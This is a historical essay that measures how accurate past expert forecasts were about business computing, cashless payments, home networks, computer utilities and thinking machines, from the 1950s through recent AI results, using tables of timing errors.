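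It did less well as a prediction about competition. J. Lyons, the British caterer that ran the first business computer, gained no lasting advantage over other food companies, and a brewer bought it in 1978. The best example in Worthington's favor is American Airlines, whose SABRE reservation system was fully running by 1964 and gave the airline an edge for years. But SABRE kept one up-to-date record of every seat, which clerks could not do at that speed, while most early buyers used the computer to do their existing paperwork.

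### IBM's panel of 1970

In 1970 IBM and GUIDE, an association of its large customers, ran a Delphi study on future uses of data processing. Wylie's *Study of Advanced Applications*, marked confidential, reported the full results in May 1971. About eighty people answered the first questionnaire. Sixty-one later allowed IBM to print their names, and about two-fifths of those worked for IBM. The rest came mainly from insurers, banks, manufacturers, and oil and chemical companies.

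The organisers asked the panel to list new uses that were more than normal extensions of existing ones. They asked it to rate each use for its effect on society, profitability and usefulness to the public, and to estimate when it would arrive, what equipment it would need and what might speed it up or delay it. The panel listed 134 uses, dropped 26 that it rated low and took the other 108 through all four rounds.

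Most of the 108 items have an explicit threshold, so this is one of the easier forecasts of its time to score. Panellists chose from periods such as 1978–80, so the table uses the middle year of the period containing the median answer. The error is zero if the event fell inside that period. Several outcome dates are approximate because nobody counted exactly what the panel defined.

| Use and threshold | Median period | Outcome | Timing error (years) |
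|---|---|---|---|
| Sales terminals linked to stock and billing, 5% of department stores | 1975–77 | Probably passed about 1975 | About 0 |
| Automatic product entry at the checkout, 1% of supermarkets | 1978–80 | First scan in 1974; just under 1% in 1978 | 0 |
| Computer-assisted typing, 1% of secretaries and typists | 1978–80 | Passed by about 1980, counting text editing alone | 0 |
| Electronic mail on offer to organisations | 1978–80 | Commercial services on sale by about 1980 | 0 |
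| Share transfer without certificates, on the day of sale | 1978–80 | Transfer by book entry from 1973; next-day settlement is still standard in 2026 | −6, or at least 47 |
| Debiting at the point of sale, 20% of metropolitan areas | 1981–85 | Between about 1990 and 1995 | 7 to 12 |
| Diagnostic advice by computer, 20% of hospitals with over 500 beds | 1978–80 | Mostly research systems throughout the 1980s | More than 10 |
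| Computer instruction replacing 20% of teaching hours | 1978–80 | Not by 2000, and probably not yet | More than 21 |

Half of these forecasts were on time, a good result over nine years, but the successful ones had low thresholds. A panel that expects scanners in one supermarket in a hundred is predicting that they will work and find their first buyers, and very little about how they will spread after that. Wylie left out this distinction in his summary, where he wrote that supermarkets would have switched to checkout terminals by 1980. Scanners had reached about a tenth of American grocery stores in 1981 and a third in 1984. A manager who read only the summary would have expected the change several years too soon.

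The accuracy of the electronic mail forecast also depends on its wording. The panel's definition included the transmission of most material that then went by first-class post. Electronic mail services went on sale on time, but the forecast was decades early if it meant replacing the post, because the volume of first-class mail in the United States kept growing until 2001.

Hospitals proved harder to computerize than shops. Wylie's panel described a system that would weigh symptoms and test results, suggest diagnoses with reasons, and recommend treatment. Researchers built such programs in the 1970s, most famously Stanford's MYCIN, which advised on infections. Few doctors used them in routine work, partly because patients' details were on paper and someone had to type them in. In 2008 fewer than one American hospital in ten had even a basic electronic record system.

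The study also shows how limited the panellists' expertise could be. Wylie counted experts both by job and by their own assessment. No panellist's job made them an expert on office work, but 37 considered themselves one. For education the figures were 2 and 20. He found that the self-declared experts gave much the same dates as everyone else, and concluded that the whole panel's answers could represent both groups. It seems at least as likely that most of the self-declared experts knew no more than the other panellists and were only more confident.

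### The society without cash or checks

Bankers of the 1960s hoped for an end to checks because they feared that the paper would swamp them. Greenberger suggested "money keys" in 1964, and Watson Jr. of IBM is widely quoted as saying in 1965 that electronic transactions might virtually eliminate the need for cash "in our lifetime".

Wylie's panel described the idea most clearly. A customer would identify herself at a terminal in the shop with a card or perhaps a fingerprint. Before she left the counter, the system would check her balance and credit, approve or refuse the purchase, debit her account and credit the store's, even if this involved three or four institutions. This describes a modern debit-card payment well.

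The panel was less sure of the checkless society than the final dates suggest. In the opening round 39 people, about half of those who answered, said it would never come about. In the final round only two out of 66 said so. Some sceptics may have dropped out in between, but asking *when* something will happen may also discourage people from saying that it won't. Panellists also thought that banks might fail to agree on a common system, and that customers would resent losing the few days between writing a check and paying for it.

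| Measure, United States | Earlier | Later | Latest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks written a year | 33 billion (1979) | About 50 billion (1995) | 11 billion (2021) |
| Families using a debit card | 18% (1995) | 47% (2001) | 59% (2004) |
| Consumer payments made in cash | 31% (2016) | 18% (2022) | 14% (2024) |

These figures come from Federal Reserve surveys. Check writing kept rising for about thirty years after bankers began to predict its end, partly because of computers. In the late 1950s American banks adopted magnetic-ink characters that machines could read, and automatic sorting then made it cheap enough to handle checks in enormous numbers.

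If Watson meant his own lifetime, he was wrong, because he died at the end of 1993, when Americans were writing nearly as many checks as they ever would. Someone born in 1965, however, has seen cash shrink to about one payment in seven. Haigh cites the cashless society as a vision that can stay exciting for decades without arriving. That was fair when he wrote it, and the forecast's timing was as bad as he implies, but his view now looks too harsh on its direction.

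### A tutor for every child

In September 1966 the Stanford philosopher Patrick Suppes, who was running some of the first trials of computer teaching in schools, made a prediction in *Scientific American*. He wrote that in a few more years computers would give millions of schoolchildren a personal tutor as well informed and responsive as Aristotle, who had taught Alexander the Great.

If "a few more years" means five, the forecast was for 1971. Its accuracy depends on what counts as a tutor. By about 1985, millions of American pupils were using computers at school, largely for drill exercises and for lessons about computers. If that counts, the timing error is 14 years and the stretch ratio is 3.8. But a drill program marks answers and picks the next exercise, while a tutor like Aristotle could presumably answer questions. Software that could answer questions on almost any school subject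 reached large numbers of children only with chatbots. Pew Research Center surveys found that 13 per cent of American teenagers, more than two million people, had used ChatGPT for schoolwork in 2023, and 26 per cent in 2024. By this stricter rule, the error is 52 years and the ratio is about 11.

The IBM panel thought computers would take over a fifth of teaching hours, mainly because schools would run out of money for teachers. Asked when a tenth of schools would have a hundred pupils per teacher, 31 of the fifty or so panellists who answered said 1980 or earlier. Instead, the ratio in public schools fell from about 22 pupils per teacher in 1970 to under 19 in 1980.

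Suppes predicted that pupils would have access to a computer tutor, but access alone doesn't show whether they learn. A pupil can ignore a program, whereas a boy with a royal tutor had a father who could make him attend.

### The office without paper

RAND's panel of 1964 expected large-scale office automation by the mid-1970s. In June 1975 *Business Week* published a report called "The Office of the Future". In it George Pake, who ran Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, foresaw a revolution in the office within twenty years. He expected to call up documents from his files on a screen and get his mail there too, and he did not know how much printed paper he would still want. Vincent Giuliano, of the consulting firm Arthur D. Little, thought that business use of paper for records and letters should be declining by 1980, and that most record-handling would be electronic by 1990.

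Pake's forecast was accurate. By 1995 many office workers in large American companies had files and mail on a screen, and he had left open how much paper they would use. Giuliano's forecast that paper use would decline was wrong for about two decades. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimates that Americans threw away 2.7 million tons of office paper in 1970, 4 million in 1980 and 7.4 million in 2000. Waste is only a proxy for use, but the rise is too large to be a measurement error. The decline began around 2000, twenty years late, and took five times as long to arrive as he had forecast (a stretch ratio of 5).

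Giuliano reasoned that people who could store and send a document electronically would stop printing it. But for about two decades computers made it much easier to write, revise and copy documents, and people printed many of them on cheap laser printers. The use of printed documents, checks and letters kept growing for 20 to 30 years after experts predicted its decline, and has since fallen a long way. These forecasts would have looked like plain failures in 1995, but now they look far too early.

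### Uses that nobody listed

A forecaster may have left out a use because he overlooked it, or only because he had no reason to mention it. Berkeley offered examples of what machines might do, so his omissions are weak evidence that he overlooked anything. IBM's panel set out to cover the main new uses in each field, and the organisers invited panellists to add to the list. It is therefore reasonable to say that the panel missed a use if the use arrived by 1985, became important in a field the panel covered, and fits no item on the list, even when read generously.

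This rule excludes some of the panel's worst judgements, because the panel considered those uses and rejected them. It gave the unattended bank teller 1.3 out of 5 for its effect on society, and about a quarter of the panel thought it would never come into use. Barclays had opened a cash machine in London in 1967, Chemical Bank had one in New York by 1969, and the United States had about 18,000 by 1980. Wylie put automatic tellers back into his written scenario for banks, with a date of 1975–80. The panel also dropped a worldwide screen service for currency prices, which Reuters began selling in 1973, and electronic filing, although the threshold for that was only one clerical worker in a thousand. These low scores are on record, so they are clearer evidence against the panel than any omission.

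The panel only partly foresaw spreadsheets. VisiCalc, the first one for personal computers, went on sale in 1979. The panel had listed simulations of cash flow and of whole enterprises, but for Fortune 500 companies, with outside services to help build the models. It did not foresee managers using small computers to redo a budget quickly themselves.

The panel listed six uses under ecology, in the year of the first Earth Day, but only two under office assistance. That fits Iklé's complaint that forecasters take their topics from recent worries.

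The panel's clearest miss was the CT scanner, which nothing on its list of medical uses resembles. On 1 October 1971, less than five months after the date on Wylie's report, doctors at a London hospital used a computer to build an image of a slice of a patient's brain from a series of X-ray measurements. CT scanners spread through large hospitals within a decade. The engineer Godfrey Hounsfield had been working on the idea at the British company EMI since 1967, so the panel could have heard about it, but none of its 61 named members worked for EMI or any other maker of X-ray machines.

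## Did they foresee computers and networks in ordinary homes?

No ordinary family could rent a mainframe, so the experts of the 1960s who expected computing at home had to explain how households would share one. Most of them expected a computer utility, an industry that would sell computing over wires from central machines, as power companies sell electricity. A household would need only a terminal, a keyboard with a printer or screen connected to a distant computer. *Taking Apart the 'Roads Ahead'* (Gooday 1998), a historian's critique of computing forecasts, calls this the common view of the decade. Even IBM's customers took it seriously, and Wylie's report on their panel has a chapter on home terminals and another on information utilities.

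### Why one big machine seemed bound to win

Time-sharing made the computer utility possible. Someone at a keyboard spends most of the time reading and thinking, and the computer can work for other people during those pauses.

Grosch's law made computer utilities look cheap. Around 1950 Herbert Grosch, an astronomer who worked for IBM, proposed a rule of thumb that a computer's power rises with the square of its cost. If so, a machine that costs ten times as much does a hundred times the work. Suppose a hundred customers each need the power of a $10,000 computer. Separate machines would cost $1 million in total, while one shared machine with the same total power would cost $100,000, or $1,000 a customer, leaving $9,000 each for wires and terminals. With 10,000 customers, the shared machine would cost $1 million, or $100 each. The biggest utility could therefore always undercut its rivals,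 which suggested that very few companies would end up supplying computing.

The rule fitted computers that makers assembled in small numbers from thousands of separate parts. It stopped working across different kinds of computer once a whole processor fitted on one chip, from 1971, and manufacturers began to sell such chips by the million. In 1981 a large IBM mainframe cost around $4 million and ran perhaps 10 million instructions a second. IBM's first personal computer, which went on sale that year, cost $1,565 in its basic form and ran roughly 300,000. At about 2,500 times the price, the mainframe should have had six million times the power under Grosch's law. It had something like 33 times. (Each of the mainframe's instructions did more work, but that can account for very little of such a large gap.)

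### Greenberger's information utility

Most of Greenberger's 1964 article was about selling computing as a utility, like electricity. He calculated that three cents would keep a large light bulb burning all night or buy about thirty thousand additions on a large computer. But he warned that the computer also had to supervise its users and move their programs around in memory, which could raise the real cost to several times that estimate. He also noted that customers direct a computation while it runs, which they don't do with electricity.

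He left open whether the government would have to regulate the industry. If private companies ran it, he expected one or two giant firms to dominate. He thought the candidates included computer makers, telephone companies and big computer users.

Greenberger's list of uses holds up well. It includes catalogue shopping from a terminal at home, insurance priced for each customer, and a stock exchange on which computers match the orders and every investor has a "seat". Computers now handle nearly all share trading, although the New York Stock Exchange kept its floor specialists, whom he thought dispensable, until 2008. He also saw that a computer utility could earn money twice from one sale, by handling the payment and then selling the data about it, much as many internet companies do now.

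He was much too optimistic about the effects. He thought automatic markets combined with automatic credit control could put the United States "within an arm's length" of stabilising its economy. The exchanges did automate, but financial crises still occurred in 1987 and 2008.

Greenberger's article ends with its only dated forecast for the home, that by 2000 online service from a commercial information utility "may be as commonplace" as the telephone was in 1964. About four in five American households had a telephone in 1964. The Census Bureau found that 42 per cent had internet access in August 2000, and the share reached four in five only around 2016. On a strict reading, even households with internet access might not count, because most of them owned the computer that did their work and paid a company only to connect it. But Greenberger wrote "may", so it is hard to call the forecast entirely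 wrong.

### Talking through computers

J. C. R. Licklider and Robert Taylor each ran computing research, at different times, at the Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA). When their paper *The Computer as a Communication Device* appeared in 1968, ARPA was planning a network of 14 computers, the future ARPANET. The paper predicted that within a few years people would communicate "more effectively through a machine than face to face".

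Gizmodo's *How We Imagined the Internet Before the Internet Even Existed* calls this prediction "downright clairvoyant", but the evidence for it was thin. Licklider and Taylor had attended a project meeting at the Stanford Research Institute, where participants sat around six shared screens. Each speaker could call up files on the screens, and anyone could point at them with a mouse. Licklider and Taylor thought the group did a week's work in two days. But everyone was in the same room, so the meeting could show only that a computer helps people who are already face to face. The two men assumed that distance would make no difference. Even now, firms that could hold every meeting by video still pay for flights, so as a general claim the prediction has not come true.

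Other parts of the article deserve the praise. Licklider and Taylor expected online communities based on common interests rather than common location, and they described the whole as a "network of networks". They expected messages and shared files to replace letters. They also described a program, OLIVER, that would take notes on what its owner read and bought, know who the owner's friends were, and handle minor matters for them. Software that records people's reading and purchases became common in the 2000s, although much of it served advertisers rather than the people it tracked.

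"The Computer as a Communication Device" (1968) covers homes less than its reputation suggests. The typical user it describes is an executive, scientist or engineer at work. Licklider and Taylor ask only near the end whether being online will be "a privilege or a right".

They estimated that someone who used the system throughout the working month would incur hourly costs of about $5 for a share of the processor, $3 for the line, $1 for the terminal, $1 for software and 70 cents for storage. With less use of the terminal and files, the total rose to $16 an hour, about the same as flying from Boston to Washington for the day if the traveller's time was worth $16 an hour. They expected processing and storage costs to keep halving every two years, as they had for two decades, which would bring the $5 below 65 cents by 1974. The price of transmission was hardly falling, so they predicted that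 it would soon be the largest cost, and this worried them more than anything else.

Licklider and Taylor seem not to have noticed that the cost of communication weakened the case for a central computer. If the distant processor costs 65 cents an hour and the line to it costs $3, a user who doesn't need anyone else's data would save money with a small computer on the desk, even if it cost four times as much to run. The utility would lose that customer even if Grosch's law still held. Licklider and Taylor insisted that interactive systems "require large, multiaccess computers", yet their own network plan put a small computer at every site to handle the messages.

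"The Computer as a Communication Device" (1968) estimated that experimental networks would take at least two years and that operational ones might reach "critical size" in six if everyone joined in. The first estimate was about right, since ARPANET linked 15 sites by the end of 1971. The accuracy of the second depends on what "critical size" means. If it means that most American university scientists could reach their colleagues over a network, that happened around 1990.

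### Baran's thirty services

Paul Baran's work is the best test of whether anyone foresaw the home market, because he made numerical forecasts of it. At RAND in the early 1960s, he devised a form of packet switching, which splits messages into small blocks and sends each one separately through a network. In a mid-1960s paper, he imagined a shopper in 2000 who would choose the hardware department on a screen, then power tools, then drills, and could check a consumer organisation's ratings before buying.

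In 1970 Paul Baran surveyed the likely market for two-way services to the home for the Institute for the Future, a forecasting group he had helped to found. *Broad-Band Interactive Communication Services to the Home* (Baran, 1975) estimated that the industry would essentially start in 1980 and grow to $20 billion a year.

Roger W. Hough and Associates' *Pilot Study to Develop a Methodology to Forecast Canadian Demand* (1979), a review for Canada's Department of Communications, describes the survey as part of a Delphi study that cost AT&T some $250,000. The sponsorship is a little unclear, because the IFTF catalogue lists a study of the telephone industry under AT&T but names a different sponsor for Baran's report on the home market. The organisers drew up a list of thirty services they thought sensible, and a panel of experts answered questions about each one. The market estimates, including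 the $20 billion, came from those answers and so reflect what experts thought other people would buy.

The list of services was very accurate. It includes banking, grocery orders, ticket reservations, a newspaper arranged to suit the reader, consumer ratings, paid work from home, and restaurant listings with menus, prices and pictures of the dishes. One reader of Boing Boing's *Prophecies of the Internet, 1971* (2011), which reproduces part of the list, scored it "30 of 30". By 2000 an American with a computer and a modem could get some version of nearly everything on it. The hardest items to achieve were a video library of all plays and movies, which no single service offers even now, and a computer that would take part in meetings as a partner.

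Another reader noticed that the people on Baran's list mostly receive things, and that nobody makes videos or writes for strangers. That is a bit harsh, since the list includes household mail, but companies supply most of the thirty services, and many arrive by fax. The general newspaper prints overnight, in time for breakfast. Elton (1991), in *Forecasting the Demand for New Broadband Services*, found that the designers of videotex, which sent pages of text to home screens over telephone or cable lines, made much the same mistake. They planned to deliver information, but communication among the customers turned out to be very important.

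Baran's dates were less accurate than his list of services. According to Roger W. Hough and Associates, he published his results again in 1975 with a second article on why nothing had happened. By 1979 almost none of the home services on a similar list from the Stanford Research Institute were in use, apart from burglar and fire alarms and a little banking by telephone. CompuServe and The Source began selling online services to American computer owners that year, so if "starting" means being on sale, Baran's forecast was a year late. But Library Systems Newsletter's *Two-way cable growth forecast* (1982) put the number of homes with two-way cable in 1981 at 60,000. Carey (1991), in *The Market for New Residential Services*, counted about a million American households with a commercial videotex subscription in December 1990, just over one in a hundred. If "starting" means that one household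 in a hundred subscribes, Baran's forecast was ten years too early.

His summary gives no date for the $20 billion, but the report behind it covered 1970 to 1990, so 1990 is a reasonable reading. Household spending on internet access in the United States probably passed $20 billion a year around 2003. That comparison makes the panel's forecast look more accurate than it was, because $20 billion in 1970 was worth about $95 billion in 2003 money. Divided among the 63 million households of 1970, the $20 billion came to $26 a month each, or 3.6 per cent of the median household's income. In 2003 a family with a fast connection paid a bit over 1 per cent.

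In *PacketCable*, a 1982 paper on a cable system his own company had developed, Baran blamed a "chicken and egg" problem. New services needed customers who already had the equipment, and customers had no reason to buy the equipment without the services. Licklider and Taylor had described the same problem for terminals in 1968. The explanation is plausible, but it leaves out whether people wanted the services at the prices on offer. Roger W. Hough and Associates complained that nearly all ideas for new services came from suppliers, and that field trials had repeatedly failed to find a growing market. Asking households might not have helped Baran much either, since Elton found no evidence that surveys of potential users help predict demand.

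Forecasts remained optimistic despite earlier failures. According to Carey, companies in the early 1980s predicted that between 4 and 25 million American households would have videotex by 1990. Even the lowest forecast was four times the actual number. In 1982 Baran's former institute expected 10 million homes to have two-way cable by 1990. Internet service over cable reached that number in 2002.

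The Canadian reviewers had a better way to spot such trouble. Consultants had estimated that Telidon, the Canadian version of videotex, might reach 600,000 sets by 1986. The reviewers assumed 3,000 sets in 1980, so reaching that figure would take growth of about 142 per cent a year for six years. They checked the early records of other inventions and found that few, mainly television and computers, had sustained even 100 per cent for that long. They correctly concluded that 600,000 was too optimistic. The government ended the programme in 1985.

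### McCarthy marks his own paper

John McCarthy, the Stanford computer scientist who gave artificial intelligence its name, was one of the first people to propose time-sharing. McCarthy (1972) set out a plan for home terminals that he had presented at a conference in Bordeaux in 1970. In 2000 he added footnotes assessing its accuracy and claimed "quite a few prophet points". The paper begins by saying that visionaries had often proposed home terminals, and he admitted in a footnote that he was the main one and had hoped to start a bandwagon.

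McCarthy judged his own forecasts, which is not ideal, but he marked many of them wrong. The paper describes a terminal that would fetch any book or newspaper and let authors publish without a publisher, so that a high school student could compete with the *New Yorker*. It also predicts that programs would recommend reading to suit a person's interests and book flights directly with the airline, both of which he marked as having happened. The predictions he marked unfulfilled included readers screening out advertising and people routinely checking whether anyone had replied to a controversial article.

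He left one important mistake unmarked. He expected readers to pay a small price for each item, which the system would automatically transfer to the author. Most online publications have relied on advertising or subscriptions instead. This mistake is probably connected to the one about advertising, because readers who won't pay for each article have to accept another way of paying.

McCarthy was more open about his mistakes on hardware. He had not anticipated the personal computer or point-and-click, had disliked the mouse, and had underestimated how many computers the service would need. He also misjudged storage. In 1970, keeping a private copy of a book on magnetic disk would have cost $5 to $10 a month, so he put his hopes in a new laser device that could store one for about $4. Over the next thirty years, manufacturers, especially IBM, improved magnetic disks so much that the laser device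 never mattered.

McCarthy's most precise forecast was about price. In 1970, a display terminal that worked over a telephone line cost about $10,000. He expected an adequate one to cost between $500 and $1,000 by 1975, even without a home market, because businesses and laboratories would buy enough of them. He later wrote in a footnote that this "didn't happen that soon, because the terminals were too elaborate".

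McCarthy may have been too hard on himself. In 1976 Lear Siegler began selling a plain text terminal, the ADM-3A, for $995. It showed 24 lines, and he had found even 35 a little short for reading, so he might not have called it adequate. If it counts, his forecast was one year off, after a tenfold fall in price. Terminals became cheap roughly when he had forecast, but families didn't buy them. By then the chips that made terminals cheap had also made it possible to sell families a computer.

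McCarthy disagreed with Greenberger that time-sharing was a natural monopoly. He thought long-distance communication was cheap enough for small firms to compete nationwide. He wanted the ownership of programs kept separate from the ownership of computers, and he noted in a footnote that personal computers had achieved this. He was right about the separation but had expected it to need deliberate policy.

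### Four years ahead

The first panel to make accurate forecasts about personal computers met in 1978. Apple, Commodore and Tandy had begun selling ready-made machines in 1977, the year of Olsen's supposed remark about computers in the home. Gray and Nilles (1983), in *Evaluating a Delphi forecast on personal computers*, compared the panel's forecasts with the situation in 1982 and found them "almost completely accurate".

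The short horizon probably explains much of this. The machines were already in shops, so the panel did not have to guess who would own them or what a home computer would look like. Anyone who assumed in 1978 that sales would keep rising and prices would keep falling would have been right about a good deal by 1982. If developments take 1.5 times as long as a forecaster expects (a stretch ratio of 1.5), a four-year forecast will be two years out, but a twenty-year forecast will be ten years out. Gray and Nilles also counted "indicators" as well as outcomes, so some forecasts may have passed because events seemed to be heading the right way. Nilles was also assessing a study he had led himself.

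A market-research paper, *Should we trust the oracle?* (1977), reached the opposite verdict on an older Delphi study. Its researchers asked the people who had made the forecasts in 1969 to review them. The forecasts had been over-optimistic, and many of the contributors were thoroughly disillusioned with the project. These forecasts had twice as long to go wrong as those in the newer study. Two studies on different questions can't settle how much the length of a forecast matters, but they show that a good score over four years is weak evidence of how a method will perform over twenty.

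### Right services, wrong machine

Under the table's rules, all the dated forecasts in this section were too early, though some of the outcome dates are estimates.

| Forecast | Expected | Outcome and rule | Timing error (years) | Stretch ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greenberger, 1964: online service as common as the telephone | 2000 | About 2016, four in five US households | 16 | 1.4 |
| Licklider and Taylor, 1968: experimental networks active | 1970 | 1971, ARPANET with 15 sites | 1 | 1.5 |
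| Licklider and Taylor, 1968: networks of critical size | 1974 | About 1990, most US university scientists | 16 | 3.7 |
| Baran, 1970: home market starts | 1980 | 1990, one US household in a hundred | 10 | 2.0 |
| Baran, 1970: $20 billion a year | 1990 (implied) | About 2003, access fees, ignoring inflation | 13 | 1.7 |
| McCarthy, 1970: terminal for $500 to $1,000 | 1975 | 1976, plain text terminal | 1 | 1.2 |

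The two forecasts that were accurate to within a year concerned a funded government research project and the price of a device. The others depended on large numbers of people adopting something. They were 10 to 16 years early regardless of how far ahead they looked, so Greenberger's error looks small as a proportion of the time his forecast covered. Pew Research Center cites a similar forecast from the videotex years, a report that expected such services to be fairly widespread by 1998, perhaps in a neighbour's home if not your own. About a quarter of Americans were online that year, so the report had allowed enough time, although it was wrong about the technology.

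These forecasters did much better on services than on machines. Shopping, banking, booking, reading and sending messages already existed in 1964, so it was not hard to imagine doing them through a screen. The errors were about who would own the computer and where it would be. Gooday seems too generous in excusing the experts on the grounds that personal computing grew out of a craze for pocket calculators that nobody could have foreseen. Moore mentioned home computers in his 1965 article on chips, though he added that they might only be terminals connected to a central machine. By 1968, someone who combined his forecast with Licklider and Taylor's figures on the cost of lines could have worked out that a computer at home might be the cheaper choice, though they would still have had to guess what people would do with it.

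The computer utility arguably did arrive, only later than forecast. Since 2006, when Amazon began renting out computing by the hour, a large share of the world's computing has moved to central data centres that charge for use, an arrangement known as cloud computing. A phone that streams a film or sends a question to a chatbot works much like McCarthy's terminal. Three companies, Amazon, Microsoft and Google, have well over half of the cloud market, close to the one or two that Greenberger forecast.

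Greenberger's 1964 article deserves more credit for forecasting the service than a reader in 1990 would have given it, but its reasons hold up less well. Modern data centres are built from mass-produced processors, so Grosch's law has nothing to do with their advantage, which comes from keeping machines busy and sharing the costs of staff, buildings and software. Their direct customers are mostly businesses. Households still buy their own computers, usually several, and each is far more powerful than anything a 1960s utility could have offered a whole town. Greenberger's most impressive forecast may be that a big computer user might end up running the utility, since Amazon was a retailer before it sold computing services.

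## How did predictions of thinking machines turn out?

The experts who forecast the computer utility expected machines to fetch, store and calculate while people did the thinking. Other experts expected computers to think as well, and several gave dates. Almost all the dates were too early, some by more than fifty years, but many of the things these experts forecast have now happened.

### Turing's five-minute game

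Alan Turing thought the question "Can machines think?" was too vague to be worth discussing, so he proposed a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Turing (1950) believed that in about fifty years computers would play so well that an average interrogator would have at most a 70 per cent chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes of questioning.

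Turing also predicted a storage capacity of about 10⁹ binary digits, or roughly 125 megabytes. A new home computer in 2000 typically had 64 or 128 megabytes of working memory, so his hardware forecast was very accurate.

Success at the game took longer. In 2014 a chatbot called Eugene Goostman fooled ten of thirty judges at an event in London, but it posed as a thirteen-year-old Ukrainian boy, which excused its poor English and its ignorance. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, published in 2025 by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California, San Diego, reported a better experiment. Interrogators talked to a person and a program side by side for five minutes. When OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was told to play a particular kind of young person, interrogators picked it as the human 73 per cent of the time. By this rule the timing error is 25 years and the stretch ratio 1.5,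 which is good for a forecast made half a century ahead.

Turing's threshold was lenient, though. ELIZA, a 1960s program that mostly turns people's statements back into questions, fooled 23 per cent of interrogators when Jones and Bergen tested it. Turing seems to have known that his test was easy. In a BBC discussion in 1952, he said that a machine would need at least a hundred years to stand a chance with no questions barred, which means not before 2052.

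Turing's forecast of fifty years matches a rough estimate of how long it would take to write the program. He could write about a thousand digits a day, so sixty people could fill his 10⁹ digits of storage in fifty years if they threw nothing away. He wanted a quicker method, and suggested building a machine like a child's mind and teaching it. Engineers made GPT-4.5 in a way much closer to this than to writing it by hand, though they needed far more storage than he allowed. Meta's LLaMa 3.1, which also passed a Turing test in 2025, has 405 billion adjustable numbers. Even at one byte each, these take up more than 3,000 times as much space as Turing's 10⁹ digits.

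Turing also predicted that by 2000 people would be able to speak of machines thinking "without expecting to be contradicted". That was not yet true in 2000. In 2026 companies sell chatbots with a "thinking" mode, but many educated people still object to the word.

### Translation in five years, perhaps three

In January 1954 Georgetown University and IBM showed reporters in New York a computer that translated Russian sentences into English. The program knew 250 words and six rules of grammar. Leon Dostert, the Georgetown scholar behind it, forecast that electronic translation "in important functional areas of several languages" might well be a fact "five, perhaps three, years hence". Hutchins (2004), a historian of machine translation, found that all the press reports mentioned both the experiment's small size and the prediction. Dostert also thought a hundred rules would be enough for 20,000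 words, but later systems of this type needed thousands of rules.

The forecast failed publicly. The US sponsors of machine translation research had set up a committee, ALPAC, chaired by John Pierce of Bell Laboratories. In a paper for the committee, Pierce (1965) noted that when the Georgetown project tried to produce useful text after eight years of work, people had to correct the output, and the result cost more than ordinary translation. ALPAC (1966) recommended research on language and on aids for human translators. Nelson (1967), in a news story for *Science*, quoted its main finding, that there had been no machine translation of general scientific text and that "none is in immediate prospect". By translation the committee meant useful text without human editing.

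ALPAC's forecast was right about the quality of machine translation but only narrowly right about its use. The US Air Force began translating Russian documents with a program called Systran in 1970, and its readers accepted rough English. The report also affected the outcome by ending substantial American funding for some twenty years, according to Hutchins (1996) in *ALPAC*, so nobody can say how soon a better-funded field would have succeeded.

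Dostert's forecast came true in a modest sense around 1977, 18 years late, when the European Commission was using Systran for its own documents and a Canadian system was translating weather bulletins from English into French. If the test is whether ordinary readers can rely on unedited translations in most subjects, the date is closer to 2016, when Google switched its free service to neural networks. The RAND panel of 1964 had expected automatic translators by 1972. The 2025 report on the field's main annual competition, by Tom Kocmi and his fellow organisers, is subtitled *Time to Stop Evaluating on Easy Test Sets*. Systems had become so good that ordinary texts no longer distinguished the best ones from the others.

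Translators also needed a machine that could read the Russian page. *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (Dreyfus, 1965), a philosopher's attack on the field that RAND published, includes two forecasts of when such a machine would exist. In 1957 the linguist Edwin Reifler expected a device within about two years that would read a whole page at a glance. In 1959 Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a well-known sceptic about machine translation, reported that the best estimates were five years. Ray Kurzweil demonstrated a machine that could read most ordinary printed type in 1976, 17 years after the date Reifler expected and 12 years after the date in the estimates Bar-Hillel reported.

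### Four predictions for 1967

Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, who worked on problem-solving programs at the Carnegie Institute of Technology and RAND, made the best-known forecasts of the period. Simon delivered them at a banquet for operations researchers in Pittsburgh on 14 November 1957, and Simon and Newell (1958), in *Heuristic Problem Solving*, published the speech. Within ten years, they said, a computer would

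- be the world's chess champion, unless the rules barred it;
- discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem;
- write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value;
- and psychologists would express most of their theories either as programs or as "qualitative statements about the characteristics of computer programs".

Conversable Economist's *1957* (2020), a blog post with long extracts from the speech, ends the fourth prediction at "qualitative statements", which would make it true of almost any theory in psychology. Dreyfus gives the full wording.

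IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match in 1997, thirty years later than forecast. In 1958 Newell, Simon and their colleague J. C. Shaw had written that the forecast needed "only moderate extrapolation" from existing programs. According to Dreyfus, the three men's program lost to a ten-year-old novice in 35 moves in October 1960.

It is harder to say when the prediction that a computer would discover and prove an important theorem came true, because "discover", "prove" and "important" can each be read strictly or loosely. Enthusiasts were already claiming successes in the early 1960s. The cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby praised a geometry program for a proof that he said the greatest mathematicians had missed for two thousand years. Dreyfus found that the theorem was the one about the equal angles of an isosceles triangle, and that Pappus had published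 the proof around 300 AD.

In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough for any map. The theorem was important, but the two men devised the argument and used the computer to check well over a thousand cases. In 1996 William McCune's program EQP itself found a proof of the Robbins conjecture, a question in algebra that had been open since the 1930s, but few mathematicians outside the subject had heard of the problem.

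The forecast came true with little room for argument in 2026. The Decoder (May 2026), in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...*, reported that an OpenAI model had disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture, about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof. The result contradicted what Erdős expected, so "discover" seems a fair word for it. In October OpenAI released a computer-checked AI proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. Dan Kagan-Kans (November 2026), in *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution*, reported that a committee of five outside experts had accepted it. The proof settles half of one of the Millennium Prize problems, a short list of the most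 important open questions in mathematics. Simon and Newell's forecast was 29 years too early if the 1996 proof counts, and 59 years too early under the stricter rule.

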